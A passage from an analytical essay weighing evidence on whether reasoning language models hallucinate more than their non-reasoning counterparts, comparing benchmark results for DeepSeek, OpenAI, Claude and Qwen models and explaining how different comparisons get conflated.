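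The model can also get stuck giving the same wrong answer, because every attempt then earns 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. DeepSeek's group scoring for R1-Zero has this weakness when all 16 responses to a question are wrong. If one is correct, that response scores about +3.9 and the others about −0.3 each, so training discourages the errors. A model that is right 1% of the time produces at least one correct response in about 15% of groups of 16.

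These arguments give good reasons why reinforcement learning might fail to remove false answers to hard questions. They explain less convincingly why a model would hallucinate more than before. Unstable updates can move a model towards true answers as well as false ones, and a model that is stuck on a wrong answer may have favoured it from the start. The theory also includes both too much randomness and too much certainty as risks, without predicting which will dominate.

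### What Li and Ng measured

Li and Ng used three tests. In TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA, the model writes an answer and another model judges whether it is truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model must choose the correct answer to a question from two candidates. The table shows some of their results, and higher scores are better. The last row is a model they trained themselves.

| Starting point or counterpart → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
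|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base → Li and Ng's model | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% |

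Li and Ng introduce the problem with six pairs of models, and the reasoning model did worse in all of them. Those pairs don't include GPT-4o and o1, whose scores appear only in the later results, where o1 did better on all three tests. Chance could explain o1's lead on TruthfulQA (817 questions) and HalluQA (450 questions), but not on HaluEval-QA (10,000 questions).

The distilled models lost far more than R1. They had no reinforcement learning of their own, so their losses are poor evidence that reinforcement learning is to blame. But QwQ-32B, which did have reinforcement learning, also scored badly, at 23.2% on TruthfulQA. Overall, the results fit the NeurIPS paper's title less well than they fit Yao and colleagues' view that the type of training matters.

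Random guessing between the two answers in HaluEval-QA should score about 50%, but eight of the 12 existing models in Li and Ng's results scored below that, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. A model is unlikely to prefer the false answer that consistently. It more probably failed to finish or gave its choice in a form the scoring didn't recognize. Such failures make a model less useful, but they aren't false statements.

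Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. They attributed most of R1's errors to a mistake in its reasoning. The next most common fault was correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and in other cases R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. This sample can't show whether reasoning did more harm than good, because it leaves out every question that R1 got right and V3 got wrong. Their explanation also depends on the written steps having led to the answer. Aryo Pradipta Gema, an Edinburgh researcher whom Metz and Weise interviewed, warned that the reasoning a model displays may not be what it is doing.

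Li and Ng then changed the reward. Their method, FSPO, splits the reasoning into sentences and uses HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, to compare each one with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise, and the average is added to the reward for the final answer. A correct answer with two supported sentences, one neutral sentence and one contradicted sentence would earn 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Training also encourages supported sentences when the final answer is wrong and discourages contradicted ones when the answer is right.

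Training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems raised its scores on all three hallucination tests. Its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, also rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Some of the gain on HaluEval-QA may come from learning to give a usable answer. But FSPO also did better on that test than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, which suggests that much depends on what the training rewards. This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of released models. Similarly, Chen and colleagues rewarded factual claims in long answers and produced a reasoning model that was more accurate than the model it started from.

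### The case that reasoning models are better

One argument that reasoning models are better is that reasoning improves recall. Turning thinking on helped Qwen3, Gemini and GPT-5 models retrieve facts that they had stored but could not produce directly. If a model would answer either way, recalling more facts correctly means it makes fewer false statements.

Results on long answers also suggest that reasoning does not inevitably cause hallucinations, because it would be hard for newer reasoning models to improve this much if it did. In HALLUHARD's three-turn conversations, thinking lowered the average hallucination rates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's own tests, a much smaller share of claims were false for gpt-5-thinking than for o3.

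The essay *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* adds that the problem of 2025 was specific to OpenAI. It cites a leaderboard of questions that can't be answered from a supplied text. The latest Gemini and Claude models declined to answer more often and hallucinated less than almost all OpenAI models. The claim may be true of questions about supplied texts, but not of closed-book recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's main models at the time, later had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience.

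The argument that reasoning models are better also has gaps. Accuracy can rise while a model also guesses more, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Minecraft questions. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models specifically to hallucinate less, so their improvement may have little to do with reasoning. The successes show that reasoning doesn't always make a model less truthful, but not that it makes models more truthful in general.

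### DeepSeek's models, test by test

More groups have tested DeepSeek's R1 against V3 than any other pair, so the DeepSeek models are the best place to check whether the gap holds across tests. The table lists results from Vectara, Yao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Li and Ng. The last three rows, from Fan and colleagues, instead compare DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on and off.

| Models | Test | Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Better |
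|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and V3 | Vectara's summaries, judged by HHEM | Summaries flagged | 14.3% | 3.9% | V3 |
| R1 and V3 | 50 pairs of these summaries, read by people | Summaries with a serious hallucination | 13 | 12 | About equal |
| R1 and V3 | SimpleQA | Accuracy | 28.5% | 23.8% | R1 |
| R1 and V3 | TriviaQA | Accuracy | 79.0% | 76.8% | R1 |
| R1 and V3 | Long answers, six question sets | Supported share of claims | 44.7% | 55.0% | V3 |
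| R1 and V3 | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 45.2% | 53.0% | V3 |
| R1 and V3 | HaluEval-QA | Correct choices | 51.8% | 70.6% | V3 |
| R1 and V3 | HalluQA | Truthful answers | 51.1% | 59.1% | V3 |
| R1-0528 and V3-0324 | Vectara's summaries, judged by HHEM | Summaries flagged | 7.7% | 8.0% | About equal |
| V3.2, thinking on and off | HALLUHARD: law, research and medicine | Hallucinated claims | 77.5% | 78.5% | On, slightly |
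| V3.2, thinking on and off | HALLUHARD: programming | Responses with a hallucination | 74.6% | 67.8% | Off |
| V3.2, thinking on and off | Short questions about obscure and invented things | Abstention | Tended to be lower | Tended to be higher | Off |

R1 did better than V3 only on the two recall tests, which report accuracy but not false answers. V3 did better on most of the tests that count unsupported or untruthful statements, so it was probably the safer model for many uses in early 2025.

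This is stronger evidence about R1, a model from January 2025, than about reasoning. The gap in summaries disappeared when DeepSeek updated both models. With V3.2, thinking made little difference to claims with citations but did more harm in programming. Someone relying on R1 alone would have expected a larger and more consistent gap.

### Which errors matter to users

Some of these rates are also better measures of harm than others. Most of R1's excess in summaries came from true statements it added, which are harmless to many readers. Wrong answers from memory and unsupported claims in long answers are harder to excuse, although a claim may be marked unsupported only because the checker failed to find the evidence.

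Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B had much lower factual precision in long answers than V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, respectively. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answers better followed the user's request, it picked R1's over V3's 55% of the time and QwQ-32B's over Qwen2.5-32B's 68% of the time. GPT-4o wasn't checking facts, so its choices don't make the unsupported claims harmless. If people have similar preferences, they may choose the less reliable answer because it reads better.

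That possibility strengthens the case for measuring hallucinations separately from user satisfaction. Pratik Verma, whose company Okahu helps businesses deal with hallucinations, told Metz and Weise that people spend a lot of time working out which responses are factual, and that this can cancel the benefit of automating a task.

### Four comparisons that people run together

The question of cause is harder, partly because people use the same words for four different comparisons.

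If other settings stay the same, running the same weights with thinking on and off isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning, but not the effect of training the model to reason. The results for Qwen3's recall and for the Minecraft questions come from this kind of comparison.

Comparing a reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart includes the effects of both thinking and training, along with every other difference between the models. R1 against V3 is an example. If researchers also test the reasoning model with thinking off, they can split the total difference into two parts:

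Total difference = (thinking off − counterpart) + (thinking on − thinking off)

The TriviaQA scores for Qwen3-14B from Yao et al. and Wang et al., when split this way, suggest that training lowered the score by nearly 2 points and thinking raised it by about 4. The gap between R1 and V3 is hard to split this way because R1 has no mode with thinking turned off.

Comparing generations, such as o1 and o3, shows whether a developer's newer reasoning model is better than its older one. Both models reason before answering, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning is the cause of any difference between them. Much of the alarm in 2025 came from this comparison.

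Comparing reasoning-effort settings shows whether more thinking changes the error rate of a model that is already thinking. The effect may be small even if turning thinking on makes a large difference. *PhantomBench* tentatively attributes GPT-OSS-20B's lower hallucination rate at medium effort to the extra text helping the model recall facts. Such comparisons can mislead if more effort leaves many responses unfinished, as it did in *PhantomBench*.

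Surveys sometimes omit these distinctions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Yao and colleagues as consistently finding higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, but all four fully trained models in their study became more accurate. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes the finding correctly, separating models that received the full training sequence from those that received only part of it.

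### HalluWorld

*HalluWorld* includes several of these comparisons in one benchmark. It uses three artificial settings: gridworlds (small maps made of tiles), chess positions, and long records of commands typed into a computer. A program determines the correct answers, so no judge is needed for scoring. In the gridworlds, some questions are about objects visible in the description. Others are about causes and effects, such as which tiles will still be passable as a flood rises one row at a time. Some maps also contain notice boards with false information.

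The table shows the share of wrong answers with thinking off and on. "On" means medium effort.

| Model | Gridworld: observed | Gridworld: causes | Gridworld: all | Chess: causes | Chess: all | Computer records: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% | 7.2% → 7.7% | 49.0% → 44.0% | 39.7% → 19.8% | 20.8% → 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% | 5.9% → 6.4% | 50.0% → 48.0% | 33.3% → 24.7% | Not compared |
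| GPT-5.5 | 0.3% → 0.4% | 24.5% → 25.3% | 4.8% → 5.0% | 43.0% → 1.0% | 48.3% → 0.3% | 13.6% → 5.9% |

For both Claude models in the gridworlds, thinking reduced errors about what the model could observe and increased errors about causes. The overall error rate rose by only half a point, which obscures both changes. *HalluWorld* suggests that careful reading helps when the answer is in the text, while predicting future events gives a model more chances to invent a step.

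That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Chess questions about causes also require a model to work out what will happen, such as whether a move would put the king in check, and thinking almost eliminated GPT-5.5's errors on them. The gridworld increase doesn't seem to come from the hardest maps either. With thinking on, the average error rate on the six causal maps that *HalluWorld* classes as hard fell from about 30% to 28% for Sonnet and from about 31% to 29% for Opus. The other three causal maps must account for most of the increase, so it may depend on a few particular puzzles.

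The gains in the other two settings should also be read with some caution. By default, models had 256 tokens for an answer and another 16,000 for thinking, so a model with thinking off had little room to work through a chess position in its answer. *HalluWorld* similarly treats the gap between thinking and standard models on the computer records as an upper limit on the real difference in ability.

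The effect of more reasoning effort varied by setting. Sonnet's errors about causes in the gridworlds rose from 19.7% with thinking off to 25.0% at low effort and 27.1% at maximum. On the computer records, its overall errors fell steadily from 20.8% to 13.8%. GPT-5.5 made most of its improvement on those records between no reasoning and low effort.

Newer generations of OpenAI's reasoning models did better. The error rate on the computer records was 21.0% for o3-mini, 10.2% for o3 and 5.9% for GPT-5.5, and the order was the same in the gridworlds and chess. On PersonQA, however, o3 gave more wrong answers than o1. o3-mini is also a smaller model, so not all of this progress comes from better training.

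*HalluWorld* counts any false claim about its artificial worlds as a hallucination, but many people would call a miscalculated chess position a reasoning error. Excluding such errors would remove much of the evidence that thinking reduces hallucination in chess, and also the evidence that it increases hallucination on gridworld questions about causes.

### Why there is no single answer

The most defensible view is that whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on the task, the model and what counts as an error. In *HalluWorld*, the direction of the effect changes between two types of question for the same Claude model. An average over such results would mostly reflect which questions the test included.

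The best objection is that results are fairly consistent on one type of test. Thakur and colleagues found that when models had no documents, thinking significantly reduced correct abstentions in eight of 13 models and significantly increased them in none. In nine models, significantly more answers changed from abstentions to premise denials than the reverse, and no model showed the opposite pattern. In five models, significantly more answers changed from abstentions to invented answers than the reverse, and only Gemma 4 31B showed the opposite pattern. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 also tended to abstain less with thinking on. Because these tests used the same weights in both modes, a difference in training can't explain the results.

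The objection is strong, but it is less general than the number of models suggests. Nine of the 13 come from Alibaba's Qwen family and three from Google, so they aren't 13 independent cases. GPT-5.2 abstained more with thinking on, and the overall decline in the Minecraft test disappears if premise denials count as abstentions. Supplying documents also removed the average effect. On *HalluWorld*'s computer records, where the model has a long text to consult, Sonnet recognized unanswerable questions slightly more often with thinking on. GPT-5.5 at medium effort did worse, but only by about four questions.

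The evidence supports a narrower claim, that thinking makes many models less likely to admit ignorance when they have no sources to consult. People who use a chatbot without web search have good reason to care about that, even if the model recalls more facts with thinking on.
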